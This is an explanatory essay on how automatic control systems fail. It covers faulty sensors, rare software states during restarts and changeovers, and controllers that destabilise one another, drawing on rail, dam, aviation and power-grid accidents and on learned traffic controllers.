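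The train control system located trains with track circuits. A transmitter at one end of a block of track sends an electrical signal through the rails to a receiver at the other end. If the signal arrives, a relay marks the block as empty. A train's wheels and axles connect the two rails and divert the signal, so the relay marks the block as occupied. This is a good design because a broken wire or a dead transmitter also makes the block count as occupied, and trains stop. But if a false signal reaches the receiver while a train is standing in the block, the relay marks the block as empty and another train can enter it.

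At Fort Totten, an amplifier in the transmitter produced unwanted pulses, which leaked to the receiver through the metal equipment rack. The pulses resembled the real signal closely enough to keep the relay up. Five days before the crash, a crew had replaced a part on the track and raised the transmitter's power from 30 to 55 per cent. In later tests, the pulses hid trains at 55 per cent but not at 30 or 60, so the fault was hard to find by trial and error.

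The fault that hid the train also stopped it. The system sent speed commands only to blocks it registered as occupied, and a train that received no command defaulted to 0 mph. For five days, nearly every train had disappeared from the system in this block, coasted through and reappeared in the next. Train 214 was following another train closely and had already slowed several times, which is probably why it stopped entirely inside the 738-foot block. The speed command for the train behind it dropped to zero at 4:56:41 p.m. and returned to 55 mph 39 seconds later. Another 48 seconds later, the collision cut power to the electrified rail. Investigators found the emergency brake button pressed in the operator's cab of the train behind.

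The system calculated speed commands from only the present state of each block, so it could not recognize a fault when a train seemed to disappear. A separate computer in the control centre did compare successive states, but it raised far too many alarms. Each week it raised about 5,000 for blocks that seemed occupied without a train and 3,000 for blocks that seemed empty with a train in them, an average of one every 76 seconds. About 100 bad circuits out of 3,000 caused most of these alarms.

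The transit authority classed these alarms as minor, so the software deleted any that staff had not acknowledged within a minute. It also removed a train from the display, without an alarm, if every trace of the train had been missing for 30 seconds. This was a reasonable way to clear more than 1,000 false "ghost trains" a week, but it would also remove a real train. Maintenance staff had opened a work order for the faulty circuit on the morning of 17 June, but nobody had acted on it by 22 June.

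The authority had a program that could find such faults. Engineers wrote it after two operators near Rosslyn station braked by hand in 2005 and stopped about 50 and 20 feet short of trains that the system had stopped detecting. The program searches the records for any train that left one block less than three seconds after entering the next. A four-car train is about 300 feet long and takes 3.7 seconds to pass a point at 55 mph, so a shorter interval means the circuit has stopped detecting the train. The engineers recommended running the program every month, but a superintendent testified that he could find no record that anyone had. They had also introduced a test that simulates a train in the middle of a block, but none of the technicians the NTSB interviewed had heard of it.

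### Taum Sauk, 2005

The Taum Sauk plant in Missouri stores energy by pumping water up to a mountaintop reservoir and later letting it run back down through turbines. Early on 14 December 2005, the pumps overfilled the reservoir because the water-level reading was wrong by only a few feet, and the spilling water washed away part of the rock embankment. *Report of Findings on the Overtopping and Embankment Breach* (2006), by staff of the US energy regulator FERC, puts the end of pumping and the start of the breach at about 5:15 a.m. The reservoir was empty 25 minutes later.

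More than a billion gallons of water ran into a state park and swept away the superintendent's house. Nobody died, but Courthouse News reports that the flood injured the family of five who lived there, while ENR's *Independent Panel Named to Investigate Missouri Reservoir Failure* mentions only three injured children.

The sensors at the Taum Sauk reservoir measured the pressure of the water above them, and the water level was calculated from that pressure. They hung in a plastic pipe on the inside of the reservoir. The owner, AmerenUE, had installed a waterproof liner in 2004. According to an independent panel's report, *Taum Sauk Upper Dam Breach* (Hendron, Ehasz and Paul, 2006), the company did not anchor the pipe with bolts because they would have pierced the liner. The pipe's other fixings deteriorated and it shifted. When a sensor rises by a foot, it has a foot less water above it,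 so the calculated level is a foot too low.

The company knew that the readings were wrong. In late September, waves broke over the wall, and two days later staff adjusted the program to allow for the difference between the real and indicated levels. In early October, they found the loose pipe. As a precaution, they set the pumps to stop two feet lower than usual, but they did not repair the instruments. The company normally filled the reservoir to within a foot of the lowest part of the wall, so the new setting left a margin of about three feet. On 14 December, the instruments indicated 1,593.7 feet, and the lowest part of the wall stood at 1,597 feet. The error had therefore grown to more than 3.3 feet. Subtracting a fixed amount works for a sensor with a constant error, but this sensor was still moving, so its error kept changing.

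Two probes near the top of the wall were a separate emergency system that should have stopped the pumps when water reached them. Someone had moved the probes higher than the wall's lowest point, so water would pour over the wall before it touched them. Someone had also changed the program so that the pumps would stop only if both probes were wet. The whole system was conventional automation, and its designers had sensibly provided a backup.

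Southeast Missourian's *Report shows Ameren Corp. moved alarm gauges before dam collapse* says the pumps filled the reservoir each night with no one on site to notice an overflow. The plant's superintendent told police he had felt pressure from his bosses after lowering the water level in October, because less water meant less electricity. Hendron and colleagues add that the reservoir had no spillway to carry off excess water safely. They mention that Cabin Creek, another pumped reservoir, in Colorado, also overflowed but survived. Its engineers had compacted the rock in its dam and kept the normal water level nine feet below the top of the wall.

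### Boeing's single sensor

The Boeing 737 MAX is the best-known case of a controller acting on one bad sensor. A software function called MCAS pushed the nose down when the wings met the air at too steep an angle. The aircraft had two vanes to measure that angle, one on each side of the nose, but MCAS used only one on each flight.

On a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, the vane in use gave readings that were far too high. MCAS turned the tailplane to lower the nose, and the pilots turned it back. Because the reading stayed too high, MCAS lowered the nose again. The failure was similar to the one caused by the stuck gas reading, except that here people were struggling against each correction. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. MCAS followed rules written by engineers and did not use machine learning.

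The aircraft had two vanes from the start, but the original software did not compare their readings. Boeing's revised software does, and it leaves MCAS off if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. It also limits MCAS to one push for each steep-angle event.

### What learning adds

A learned controller could also receive any of these bad readings and have to act on it. Learning adds another difficulty, because engineers have reason to trust the controller's behaviour only within its operating range, the conditions for which they designed, trained and tested it. Outside that range it still produces an output, often with high confidence.

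Suppose a learned signal controller computes a score for each of two green phases and turns the difference between the scores, d, into a probability that the first phase is better:

probability = 1 / (1 + e^−d)

The longest queue in training was 20 cars, for which d was 2 and the probability 88 per cent. After a concert, 60 cars are waiting. If the scores grow in proportion to the queue, d rises to 6 and the probability to 99.8 per cent. The controller's stated confidence has increased even though this queue is three times as long as any in training. Real networks are more complicated, but many common designs extrapolate in a similar way.

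A conventional formula can also extrapolate badly, but engineers can read it and work out in advance what it would do with 60 cars. With a learned controller, they have to run tests to find out, and they can only test the conditions they think of. Gartner's scenario of a model that mistakes ordinary electricity demand for instability would be a failure of this kind.

A wrong reading can look like a familiar condition. Suppose the only detector on a side road fails at five in the afternoon and reports no cars. The side road was empty every night in the controller's training, thousands of times in all, so the controller keeps the main road green while the queue on the side road grows. Conventional signal controllers often have a rule that if a detector has reported no cars for too long, the controller assumes a car is waiting and gives the side road a regular turn. Training does not give a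 learned controller this rule, but engineers can add it.

Cities also change after training ends. When a school opens, a factory closes, or electric cars start charging at six in the evening, the controller becomes less accurate even though nobody has changed it. Traffic-R1 bases its routine signal plans on a forecast from the past 30 days of data. If a new school added 300 cars an hour to a road and the forecast were an average of those 30 days, it would still be 150 cars an hour too low after 15 days, while a model that nobody retrained would stay 300 too low. The actual forecasting program is probably more sophisticated than an average.

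Drift can be worst for a small group. Suppose a street lamp's camera misses 2 per cent of the people on a crossing. Electric scooters then become popular, and their riders make up a tenth of the people crossing. The camera misses half of these riders, who cross in dim light, but the overall miss rate rises to 6.8 per cent, which an operator might put down to dirt on the lens.

Retraining is the usual remedy, but it is risky when the cause of a change is unknown. A sudden fall in measured traffic may mean that a factory has closed or that a detector has broken, and the two can look identical in the data. A system that retrains automatically on recent measurements may learn to treat the broken detector's readings as normal. Someone has to find out the cause, possibly by visiting the site.

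### What the recent trials tested

Recent trials of learned traffic control provide little evidence about how it handles wrong measurements or unfamiliar conditions. The field trial of Traffic-R1 supports its use at ten junctions on weekday evenings, but provides no evidence about how it performs in snow, on a public holiday, or when detectors fail.

The model's test on unusual incidents came closer, but it used written descriptions, which usually include the facts needed for a decision. A controller at a real junction may have to infer a crash from a detector that has stopped counting.

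The Toronto simulation has a related limit, because in a simulation the program has the position of every vehicle and the readings are correct unless the experimenters deliberately introduce errors.

A more useful experiment would run the same traffic twice, once with every detector working and once with, for example, one in ten broken, and report the longest waits as well as the average. It should also test a fixed timetable, which needs no detectors and so is unaffected when they fail. If a learned controller saved 19 per cent of travel time with good readings, the best result in Toronto, but doubled travel time with bad ones, a figure invented here for illustration, its advantage would vanish once readings were bad 16 per cent of the time. A city would need the real figure, which would have to be measured, to tell whether its maintenance was good enough for the controller.

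### Plausibility checks and time stamps

The simplest defence against wrong measurements is to check whether a reading is physically possible. Software can reject values outside a sensible range, changes that are too fast, and readings that contradict each other.

A check of this last kind could have caught the error at Taum Sauk. The basin covered 55 acres, so an error of 3.3 feet near the top corresponds to about 180 acre-feet, or 4 per cent of the reservoir's capacity. If the operators had kept a running total of the water pumped in and let out, accurate to better than 4 per cent over a night's filling, it would have differed from the level sensors' readings before the water reached the top. They would have needed to reset the total to a known level periodically, because small errors in flow add up.

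Plausibility checks fail when the wrong value is believable. No range check would catch a false reading of an empty side road, and no limit on sudden change would catch a sensor that drifts by an inch a day. At Merrimack Valley, a pressure close to zero in a live main should have looked suspicious, but a regulator has to respond to real drops in pressure, and a check also needs a response for when a reading fails it. Closing the valve would have prevented the explosions, but it would also have cut off the gas and put out the pilot lights in every house. In Washington the check was good, but the authority apparently did not run it.

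Time stamps let a controller detect readings that were correct when taken but are now out of date. If a train is moving at 20 metres per second, a position that is three seconds old is wrong by 60 metres. If each message carries the time of its measurement, the controller can discard any that are too old and treat the position as unknown. With a two-second limit, designers must add 40 metres to the gap between trains at this speed to cover the age of the data. A shorter limit allows a smaller gap but will stop trains whenever the radio link is slow.

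The method assumes that clocks agree and that each timestamp shows when the measurement was taken. If a communications box repeats the last value it received and adds the current time, a dead sensor's readings will look current. Timestamps also don't show where a measurement was taken, so checking them would not have caught the pressure reading from the abandoned iron main, which was up to date.

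### Sensor voting

With three sensors, a controller can use the middle reading. If the sensors show 12, 11.8 and 0, the middle reading is 11.8 and the average is 7.9, so the broken sensor has almost no influence on the middle reading but lowers the average considerably. Taum Sauk's controls used an average, which includes part of any single sensor's error and all of an error that the sensors share.

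Comparing two sensors shows when they disagree but not which is right. That is enough for the 737 MAX, because the aircraft can fly without MCAS. A railway needs train detection to run, so when its sensors disagree it has to treat the track as occupied and stop the trains.

For alarms and emergency stops, the voting rule trades missed dangers against false stops. Suppose each probe at the top of a reservoir has a 5 per cent chance of failing to respond to water and a 2 per cent chance of responding when it is dry, and that the probes fail independently:

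| The pumps stop when | Chance of missing a real overfill | Chance of a false stop |
|---|---|---|
| One probe, the only one, is wet | 5% | 2% |
| Either of two probes is wet | 0.25% | 3.96% |
| Both of two probes are wet | 9.75% | 0.04% |
| Any two of three probes are wet | 0.73% | 0.12% |

Requiring both probes to detect high water before the pumps stop, as at Taum Sauk, nearly eliminates false stops, but it makes the pair almost twice as likely as a single probe to miss an overfill. A third probe costs some money, but if any two of the three can stop the pumps, the system does better than a single probe in both respects. No voting rule could have prevented the overflow at Taum Sauk, though, because both probes were above the low point of the wall.

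The figures in the table also depend on the probes failing independently, but identical devices in the same place often fail together. Designers therefore prefer diverse sensors, which measure the same thing by different physical means. For example, a radar and a wire loop in the road are unlikely to fail together in fog. Diversity helps less if technicians calibrate one sensor against the other, because any error in the reference sensor then passes to the one being calibrated.

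### Detectors of unfamiliar input

A further defence for learned controllers is a program that estimates whether the current input resembles the training data. One method measures the distance from the input to the nearest training examples. Another trains several models separately and measures how much their answers differ, because they are expected to agree where they had plenty of data and disagree where they had little. The designers choose a threshold for the distance or disagreement, above which a fallback, such as a fixed signal timetable, takes over.

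The threshold determines how often the detector rejects familiar inputs (false alarms) and accepts unfamiliar ones (misses). Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms.

Even a detector with good rates can produce mostly false alarms, because unfamiliar conditions are rare. A signal controller at one junction that makes a decision every five seconds makes 17,280 a day. If one input in 1,000 is truly unfamiliar, a detector that catches 90 per cent of those and gives false alarms on 1 per cent of the rest will produce about 16 correct alarms a day and 173 false ones, so about eleven alarms in twelve will be false. A city with 1,000 such junctions would have nearly 190,000 alarms a day, compared with roughly 8,000 a week in the Washington control centre.

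The dangerous fault in Washington was rare too. After the accident, technicians tested 1,482 track circuits and found 82 with leaking pulses like those at Fort Totten, but only eight had pulses strong enough to need correction. A test with a 1 per cent false-alarm rate would have flagged about 15 sound circuits along with those eight. That is acceptable for a one-off inspection, since a technician can check 23 circuits in a few days, but much less so for an alarm system that repeats the test every few seconds.

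Designers can make the system wait for several alarms in a row before it switches to the fallback. False alarms tend to occur together, because whatever made one input look odd, such as low sun on a camera, is usually still there five seconds later. Three in a row are therefore more common than the one in a million sets of three decisions expected if false alarms were independent. Waiting also delays the fallback by ten seconds or more, which is tolerable for a traffic signal but far too slow for a power network.

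The miss rate is less trustworthy than the false alarm rate. Engineers can estimate false alarms from plentiful data on ordinary days, but to estimate misses they need examples of unfamiliar conditions, and they can collect only the kinds they think of. A detector that catches 90 per cent of simulated snowstorms and road closures may catch far fewer of the conditions nobody thought to simulate. It may also miss the dead traffic sensor on the side road, unless it has information, such as the time of day or the traffic at the next junction, that makes an empty road at five in the afternoon look unusual.

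## Software errors in rare states and after a switch to backup

Even with accurate sensors and ordinary traffic, a controller can fail because its program has entered a rare state. Software does not wear out, so a fault is there from the start. It causes a failure only when a particular combination of timing, data and operating mode makes the computer run the faulty code, which may take years.

Start-up and changeover to a backup are rare states. A train controller that updates every tenth of a second runs its normal code 864,000 times a day, so most mistakes in that code show up quickly. The code for handing over to a backup might run once a year, and it has to rebuild information that the normal code only keeps up to date, such as which routes are locked. Running old and new equipment together creates more rare states, because engineers usually design and test each system largely on its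 own.

The UK Rail Accident Investigation Branch's *Report 17/2019 Cambrian Coast line* (2019) says that testing every combination in complex safety software is not practicable. Even forty on/off conditions have about a trillion combinations, which would take 35 years to test at a thousand per second, and the order of events can matter too.

### Hong Kong, 2019

At 2:44 a.m. on 18 March 2019, outside service hours, two metro trains collided at Central station in Hong Kong while staff rehearsed a switch to a backup computer. The operator, MTR, was testing new signalling for its Tsuen Wan Line. In this kind of signalling, called communications-based train control (CBTC), trains report their position and speed by radio. A zone controller, the computer in charge of one stretch of line, works out how far each train may go. The software was conventional and used no machine learning.

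*Investigation Report on Incident of the New Signalling System Testing* (2019), by the government's engineering regulator, EMSD, explains the design. The stretch of line had three zone controllers. The first was in charge, and the second always held the same data. The third was a "warm standby" that received updates every 100 milliseconds. These updates deliberately left out six kinds of route data, because if bad data brought down the first two controllers, copying everything would bring down the third as well. The third controller therefore had to rebuild the missing data when it took over.

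One of the six kinds of data covered conflict zones, which are places, such as crossovers, that two trains must never occupy at the same time. A subroutine had to rebuild this data by combining stored data with live readings from the track equipment. A code change in July 2017 contained an error that kept this subroutine from running. When the third controller took over, it had no conflict zone for the crossover at Central, so automatic train protection (ATP) let two trains onto it, one arriving at 19 km/h and the other leaving at 31 km/h. The captain of the arriving train pressed the emergency button but could not stop in time. Both captains went to hospital and left the same day.

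The error went undetected through 20 months of checks. The design documents named some of the data that the third controller would not receive but did not mention conflict zones, so reviewers had no written requirement to compare the code with. The contractor's risk assessment did not fully cover the third controller, and nobody had fully simulated conflicting routes with the first two controllers down. After the accident, engineers reproduced the collision by running the same software on simulators in Hong Kong and Toronto. A simulation beforehand would very probably have exposed the error.

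In February 2019, MTR's independent safety assessor had also warned that the chance of an unsafe event was unacceptably high, because the core software still contained many latent anomalies after certification. MTR postponed the opening by six months but continued the drills. Waiting for the next software version would not have prevented the collision, because that version did not include a fix for this error. EMSD's experts found that nobody had clearly advised MTR to stop the drills.

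The third controller existed because MTR wanted trains to keep running even if two computers failed. That aim was reasonable, since trains stopped in tunnels are also a hazard. But the extra backup added a state that hardly anyone had examined, and one of the regulator's consultants found it unclear whether the backup was needed or useful.

### Joo Koon, 2017

Sixteen months earlier, a train in Singapore had hit a stationary one at Joo Koon station. The signalling again used conventional software, supplied by Thales, one of the two firms behind the Hong Kong system. Singapore was replacing its signalling in stages. The new system controlled trains on a recent extension, while the old one controlled the rest of the line, where the new system ran in a passive mode and only collected data.

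Both systems placed a protective "bubble" around each train to keep others away. Land Transport Guru, a website about Singapore's transport, sets out the findings that the Land Transport Authority (LTA) released in December 2017:

1. A train developed a fault that stopped it communicating with the new system. By design, the system placed a special bubble around it.
2. The train crossed the only set of points, or movable rails, that engineers had not yet fully converted. The passive system registered these points as "moving" indefinitely, a case its software did not allow for, and failed to carry the bubble across them.
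3. Thales had linked the passive and active systems for the first time the day before. While they were separate, a new bubble would have formed when the train reached the extension. This time none did.
4. At Joo Koon, opening the platform doors marked the platform as occupied, and the train behind stopped 36 metres short. Closing the doors removed that protection. The second train set off automatically and hit the first ten seconds later, at about 16 km/h.

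The Singapore train collision injured 37 people, all of whom left hospital within a week, according to Khaw's *Written Reply by Minister for Transport Khaw Boon Wan to Parliamentary Question* (2018). The second train had an emergency stop button, but its captain had no reason to expect a collision. Khaw's *Oral Reply by Minister for Transport Khaw Boon Wan to Parliamentary Question* (2018) states that neither the captains nor the control centre knew the bubble could disappear, and that only a specific sequence of failures could remove it.

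At Joo Koon and in Hong Kong, a computer lost a record of danger during a transition and then treated the missing record as permission to proceed. The track circuits in Washington had the safer default of treating a missing signal as a train. In the week of the Hong Kong accident, Chua (2019), LTA's deputy chief executive for infrastructure, wrote in *Causes for Joo Koon station, Hong Kong MTR incidents different* that the two causes were "completely different". That is true of the triggers, which were a skipped subroutine in one case and a mismatch between old and new signalling in the other.

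LTA separated the extension from the rest of the line until May 2018, when the whole line could use the new system. Chua reports that trains ran 556,000 kilometres between failures in 2018, up from 115,000 the year before. That is good evidence that the service became more reliable, but we can infer little from it about failures as rare as the one at Joo Koon.

### A restart that erased speed limits

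A month before Joo Koon, a computer restart on the Cambrian Coast line in Wales removed seven temporary speed limits without anyone noticing. The signalling computer, also conventional, restarted itself late on 19 October 2017, as it did 10 to 12 times a year. Each restart wiped the temporary limits from its memory, and a second computer had to resend them. According to RAIB, the part of the program responsible for resending them had failed, probably because of a corrupted database.

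The same part of the program also updated the signallers' screen, so the screen kept its old display, with green flags indicating that every limit was in force. The next morning a train passed at about 80 km/h where the limit was 30 km/h to give people at a level crossing time to see trains coming. Nobody was hurt, and the driver reported the fault. Three earlier trains had passed over the line without anyone reporting the fault.

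The designers knew that the second computer was not reliable enough on its own. Engineers grade safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 to 4, based on how rarely they may fail dangerously. The second computer met level 2 but the task needed level 4, so the designers added a visual check by the signallers. The check could not catch this failure because its information came from the part that had failed. A French high-speed line with a similar system avoided the problem by storing the limits in memory that survives a restart.

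This is called a silent failure because nothing tells the people in charge that the system has stopped doing its job. In RAIB's *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (2019), the chief inspector says, "Digital railways need to detect when they have failed".

### Hong Kong's postponement, 2020

MTR found its next signalling fault before it could affect passengers. On 11 September 2020, it postponed the launch of new signalling on the East Rail Line, which was due the next day. The investigations appended to MTR Corporation's *MTR Announces Launch of East Rail Line New Signalling System* (2021) traced the problem to a conventional software module that the contractor, Siemens, had added to give the control room more information about faults.

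The added module sent so much data to the train-tracking module that the tracking fell behind. This happened after events such as a restart, a faulty data link coming back, or controllers changing responsibilities at their terminals. The computer could then still place a train before a junction that the train had already passed. The route-setting program would set that train's route a second time, and the next train could take it to the wrong destination. Trains could also block each other for an estimated 20 minutes.

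The investigators classed this as a reliability fault, not a safety fault, because ATP and the interlocking (the logic that prevents conflicting routes) used the trains' real positions and would still have kept them apart. The independent safety assessor agreed, and the judgement seems right. But the delay also produced false alarms about trains passing red signals, and staff who see many false alarms may stop acting on real ones.

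Engineers had noticed the fault in a test on 11 May. Siemens and MTR thought it could wait until after the opening, and that changing the logging settings would reduce it in the meantime. Tests later showed that the change made no notable difference. Switching off the added module, installing a faster server and changing the route-setting software fixed the problem, and the line opened with its new signalling on 6 February 2021. Monitoring software can cause harm even though it controls nothing, because it shares processing time with control software.

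### Race conditions and the 2003 blackout

Some rare states last only microseconds. In a race condition, the result depends on which of two processes reaches shared data first. Suppose two processes in a power company's control room write alarms into one list, and a counter holds the number of the next free line, currently 5.

| Step | Process A | Process B | Counter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads 5 from the counter | | 5 |
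| 2 | | Reads 5 from the counter | 5 |
| 3 | Writes "power line lost" on line 5 | | 5 |
| 4 | | Writes "low voltage" on line 5 | 5 |
| 5 | Sets the counter to 6 | | 6 |
| 6 | | Sets the counter to 6 | 6 |

The first alarm is gone, and neither process has reported an error. If B had started after A finished, the alarms would be on lines 5 and 6. The usual fix is a lock, which makes B wait until A has finished.

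If each process needs one microsecond to do this and runs once a minute at a random moment, the processes will overlap about once in 57 years. A month-long test would almost certainly miss the fault. During a storm, when operators most need their alarms, each process might run once a second. Overlaps would then be 3,600 times as frequent, or about one every six days.

A race condition silenced the alarms at the Ohio utility FirstEnergy on 14 August 2003, before the largest blackout in North American history. Two processes wrote to the same data at once, and the damaged data sent the alarm program into an endless loop. General Electric, which supplied this conventional software, said the software had run for more than three million hours without the error appearing.

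The alarm function failed at about 2:14 p.m., according to BTW Media, although IT World Canada puts the start of the malfunction at 2:40. The main server failed at 2:41, and the system switched to its backup. But the alarm program was still stalled when it transferred, and the backup failed at 2:54. When the first power line failed at 3:05, the operators received no alarm. They learned that something was wrong at 3:42, when the lights in their own building flickered. By then they had missed the loss of three high-voltage lines that had touched trees, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Task Force Reports on Failures Behind Blackout*. The failures cascaded across the grid, and 50 million people lost power.

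BTW Media objects to attributing the blackout to one software bug, and the timing supports the objection. The grid was still within its operating limits just before 3:05, almost an hour after the alarms had stopped. The bug took away 37 minutes in which the operators might have acted, but it did not make trees touch the lines. A quiet alarm screen could mean either that the grid was healthy or that the alarm program had stopped working. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Causes of the August 14th Blackout* lists, among other causes, FirstEnergy's lack of procedures to keep operators aware of whether their monitoring tools were working.

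### Therac-25

The best-known race condition in medicine was in the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine with conventional software. It gave six patients in the United States and Canada massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987, and several died. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner published the standard account in 1993.

The machine could treat patients with an electron beam or fire a far stronger beam at a metal target to produce X-rays. In Texas in 1986, an operator selected X-rays by mistake and corrected the entry to electrons within about eight seconds, while the machine was still setting its magnets. The program missed part of the correction, and the machine fired the strong beam with no target in its path. Only fast typing triggered the fault, so it didn't appear until operators had become practised.

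An older model, the Therac-20, had a similar software error, but it also had hardware interlocks, separate circuits that stopped the beam if the settings did not match. The error therefore blew fuses and harmed nobody. The manufacturer left these interlocks out of the Therac-25 and relied on software. The interlocks were much of the reason for the Therac-20's good safety record, but that record had made the software seem safe.

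### Restart and changeover tests

The most direct remedy is to create the rare state on purpose. Engineers can switch off the main controller while trains stand in awkward places, then compare the backup's record of the line with the real positions before any train moves. They should do this in a simulator first. The Hong Kong drill was a changeover test that exposed the error, but it was run with 34 trains on the track.

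Such tests can easily miss a fault that needs exact timing. If a fault appears in one changeover in 1,000, 100 tests have a 90 per cent chance of missing it. At Joo Koon, someone would also have had to think of testing the combination of a train with a dead radio, one unconverted set of points and a day-old link.

MTR prepared much more thoroughly for its second attempt to introduce new signalling on the Tsuen Wan Line. The Standard's *MTR Tsuen Wan Line new signaling system starts March 15* describes large-scale simulations and 18 months of track tests, in which every train ran at least 200 kilometres. When the system entered service on 15 March 2026, some trains stopped slightly out of position and their captains had to reposition them manually, according to RTHK's *Minor issues, but new signalling system runs well* (2026). MTR is sensibly keeping the old signalling as a backup for an initial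 period, but this adds another changeover to test, the switch back to the old system.

### Heartbeat signals

A heartbeat is a short message that a program sends at regular intervals to show that it is running. If the messages stop, a separate device called a watchdog raises an alarm or restarts the program. With a heartbeat every ten seconds and an alarm after three missed beats, FirstEnergy's operators could have known within about half a minute that their alarm program had stalled, as long as the stall also stopped the heartbeat.

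That condition is often not met, because one part of a program can keep sending heartbeats after another part has failed. In Wales, only one part of the program had failed. In Hong Kong, the third controller was running and would have sent normal heartbeats while two trains approached the crossover.

A better heartbeat tests the whole job. For example, a control room can send a dummy alarm through the entire system every minute and check that it reaches the operators' screen. For speed limits, a separate program can read the values the signalling computer actually holds and show them on the screen. These checks test only the chosen message, so a system that delivers the dummy alarm could still fail when a thousand real alarms arrive at once.

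### Formal verification of interlocking

Testing samples a program's behaviour, while formal verification proves mathematically that a stated rule holds in every state the program can reach. Take two routes, A and B, that cross the same piece of track. Each is either set (1) or clear (0). The logic handles one request at a time and has two rules:

- set A only if B = 0
- set B only if A = 0

The safety requirement is that A and B are never both 1. It holds at the start, when both are 0. The logic could break it only by setting one route to 1 while the other was already 1, which the rules forbid. The requirement therefore holds after every step, a guarantee that no number of tests could provide.

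Real interlockings have far more variables. With 300 variables, there are about 2 × 10^90 combinations, too many to list, so verification software uses logical formulas that cover huge sets of states at once. Engineers have used formal proof in practice to develop safety software for Line 14 of the Paris Métro, which has run without drivers since 1998.

The proof above covers only the values of A and B in a computer's memory. If a backup takes over with both at 0 while a train is standing on route B, it can set A to 1 and send a second train onto the crossing. The trains would collide, even though the proof is still correct that A and B are never both 1.

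To rule this out, engineers have to include the takeover in the model and state the requirement in terms of trains, for example that the logic may set A only if no train is on B. The proof will then fail until the start-up code checks the track for trains before setting any route. Formal verification might have caught the Hong Kong error, but only if someone had specified that the third controller must rebuild its conflict zones, a requirement the design documents left out. It would not have helped in Washington, because it assumes the sensor data is correct.

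### Learned controllers and code written by AI

A learned controller runs inside ordinary software that starts it, supplies its measurements and switches to a backup. That software can have all the faults described above, and learning adds another. Many learned controllers keep a summary of recent measurements in memory, which a restart erases. If every training run in the simulator begins with an empty road and an empty memory, the controller learns to associate an empty memory with an empty road. A restart at 5:30 p.m. leaves it with an empty memory and a full road, a combination that never occurred in training. Engineers can start some training runs in the middle of simulated rush hour, or use a fixed timetable after each restart until the memory has refilled.

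Engineers often run a new controller in passive mode first, where its decisions have no effect. This is a good way to test a learned controller, but the Joo Koon train collision shows that connecting the passive system to the live one needs its own tests, even if the passive system has run for months without trouble.

Engineers can still read, test and formally verify conventional control code when a language model writes it. None of these accidents involved such code, and little has been published on how it behaves during restarts, so any lesson is an inference. In the Hong Kong case, the design documents did not say that conflict zones needed rebuilding, so a model working from them might have omitted that step. If the model also wrote the tests, they would probably have had the same gap.

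Asking a second model to check the first may not help much, because models trained on similar text can make similar mistakes. EMSD's consultants raised a similar concern about the human team that assessed the software, which they did not consider independent enough because it came from another group within the supplier.

AI also makes it easier to change code, and frequent changes are risky for parts that seldom run. The Hong Kong error came from a modification, as did some of the incidents HSE studied. Engineers would catch more of these errors if they repeated every changeover test after each modification, but a city that accepts weekly software updates would need to automate those tests in a simulator.

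## Automatic controllers that destabilise one another

Controllers can fail as a group even when each has accurate measurements, sound software and a sensible objective. Each corrects the error it measures without accounting for the corrections the others are making at the same time. Any delay in the measurements makes the problem worse.

### Late corrections

Let x be the imbalance on a small power network, in megawatts (MW), with positive values meaning too much generation. At each step, a controller removes a fraction K of the imbalance it has measured. If the measurement is fresh:

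x(k+1) = x(k) − K·x(k) = (1 − K)·x(k)

The imbalance dies away if 1 − K lies between −1 and 1, so K can be anything between 0 and 2. If the measurement is one step old, the rule becomes:

x(k+1) = x(k) − K·x(k−1)

Substituting a solution of the form x(k) = z^k gives z² − z + K = 0, and the imbalance dies away only if both values of z have a size below 1. When K is above 0.25, these values are complex numbers of size √K, so x oscillates. The system is therefore stable only for K between 0 and 1, half the range it had without the delay.

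Suppose three controllers, each with K = 0.4, correct the same imbalance. Their corrections add up, so together they act like one controller with K = 1.2. The table shows what happens after a sudden surplus of 100 MW.

| Step | One controller, delayed | Three controllers, delayed | Three controllers, no delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | −20 |
| 2 | 60 | −20 | 4 |
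| 3 | 20 | −140 | −1 |
| 4 | −4 | −116 | 0 |
| 5 | −12 | 52 | 0 |
| 6 | −10 | 191 | 0 |
| 7 | −6 | 129 | 0 |
| 8 | −1 | −101 | 0 |
| 9 | 1 | −255 | 0 |

With the delay, the swings of the three controllers grow by about 10 per cent a step and double roughly every eight steps. Each controller would pass a test on its own, and two together would settle, though slowly. Adding the third makes the system unstable, and an engineer would probably suspect a defect in that device, although it is identical to the others. The limit on K falls further as the measurements get older. If they are two steps old, the limit is about 0.62, which two of these controllers already exceed.

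Training can cause the same problem in a learned controller. If nothing else in the simulator reacts to the imbalance, the controller may well settle on K = 0.4, which works until a city installs three such controllers. Training several controllers together helps, but only for the number and type that the engineers simulated. This is an inference from the arithmetic, not from a recorded accident.

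### Synchronised demand

Electric-car chargers, home batteries and thermostats can all be programmed to use power when it is cheap. Suppose a district's supply can carry 10 MW, and the district has 2,000 cars with 7 kW chargers, which together draw 14 MW. All other demand is 4 MW. The supplier sets a low price if demand in the last interval was below 10 MW and a high price otherwise. Every charger runs only when the price is low.

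Demand in the district starts at 4 MW, so the electricity price is low and all the electric cars charge. This raises demand to 18 MW, so the price goes up and all the cars stop. Demand then alternates between 4 and 18 MW, and protection equipment on the overloaded supply may disconnect the whole district, including the street lights. Adding 500 batteries of 5 kW, which charge at the low price and discharge at the high one, widens the swing to between 1.5 and 20.5 MW, even though each device's response to the price makes sense for its owner.

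Thermostats can cause swings in electricity demand even when the price does not respond to that demand. A thousand 2-kilowatt heaters that each run a quarter of the time, at unrelated moments, draw about 500 kilowatts. If a high price switches them all off for an hour, the homes cool down together, and when the price drops the heaters may all come on at once and draw 2,000 kilowatts.

In *Volatility of Power Grids Under Real-Time Pricing* (2012), Roozbehani, Dahleh and Mitter analysed this feedback mathematically and in simulation. They found that passing wholesale prices directly to consumers could make both prices and demand more volatile, especially if consumers responded strongly to price. Related field evidence comes from generators, which also follow the market. *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), by the American research institute EPRI, notes that schedule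 changes at the top of the hour have historically contributed to oscillations in Spain's grid. This supports the general mechanism, though power stations changing output on the hour differ from cars responding to a price.

### Iberia, 2025

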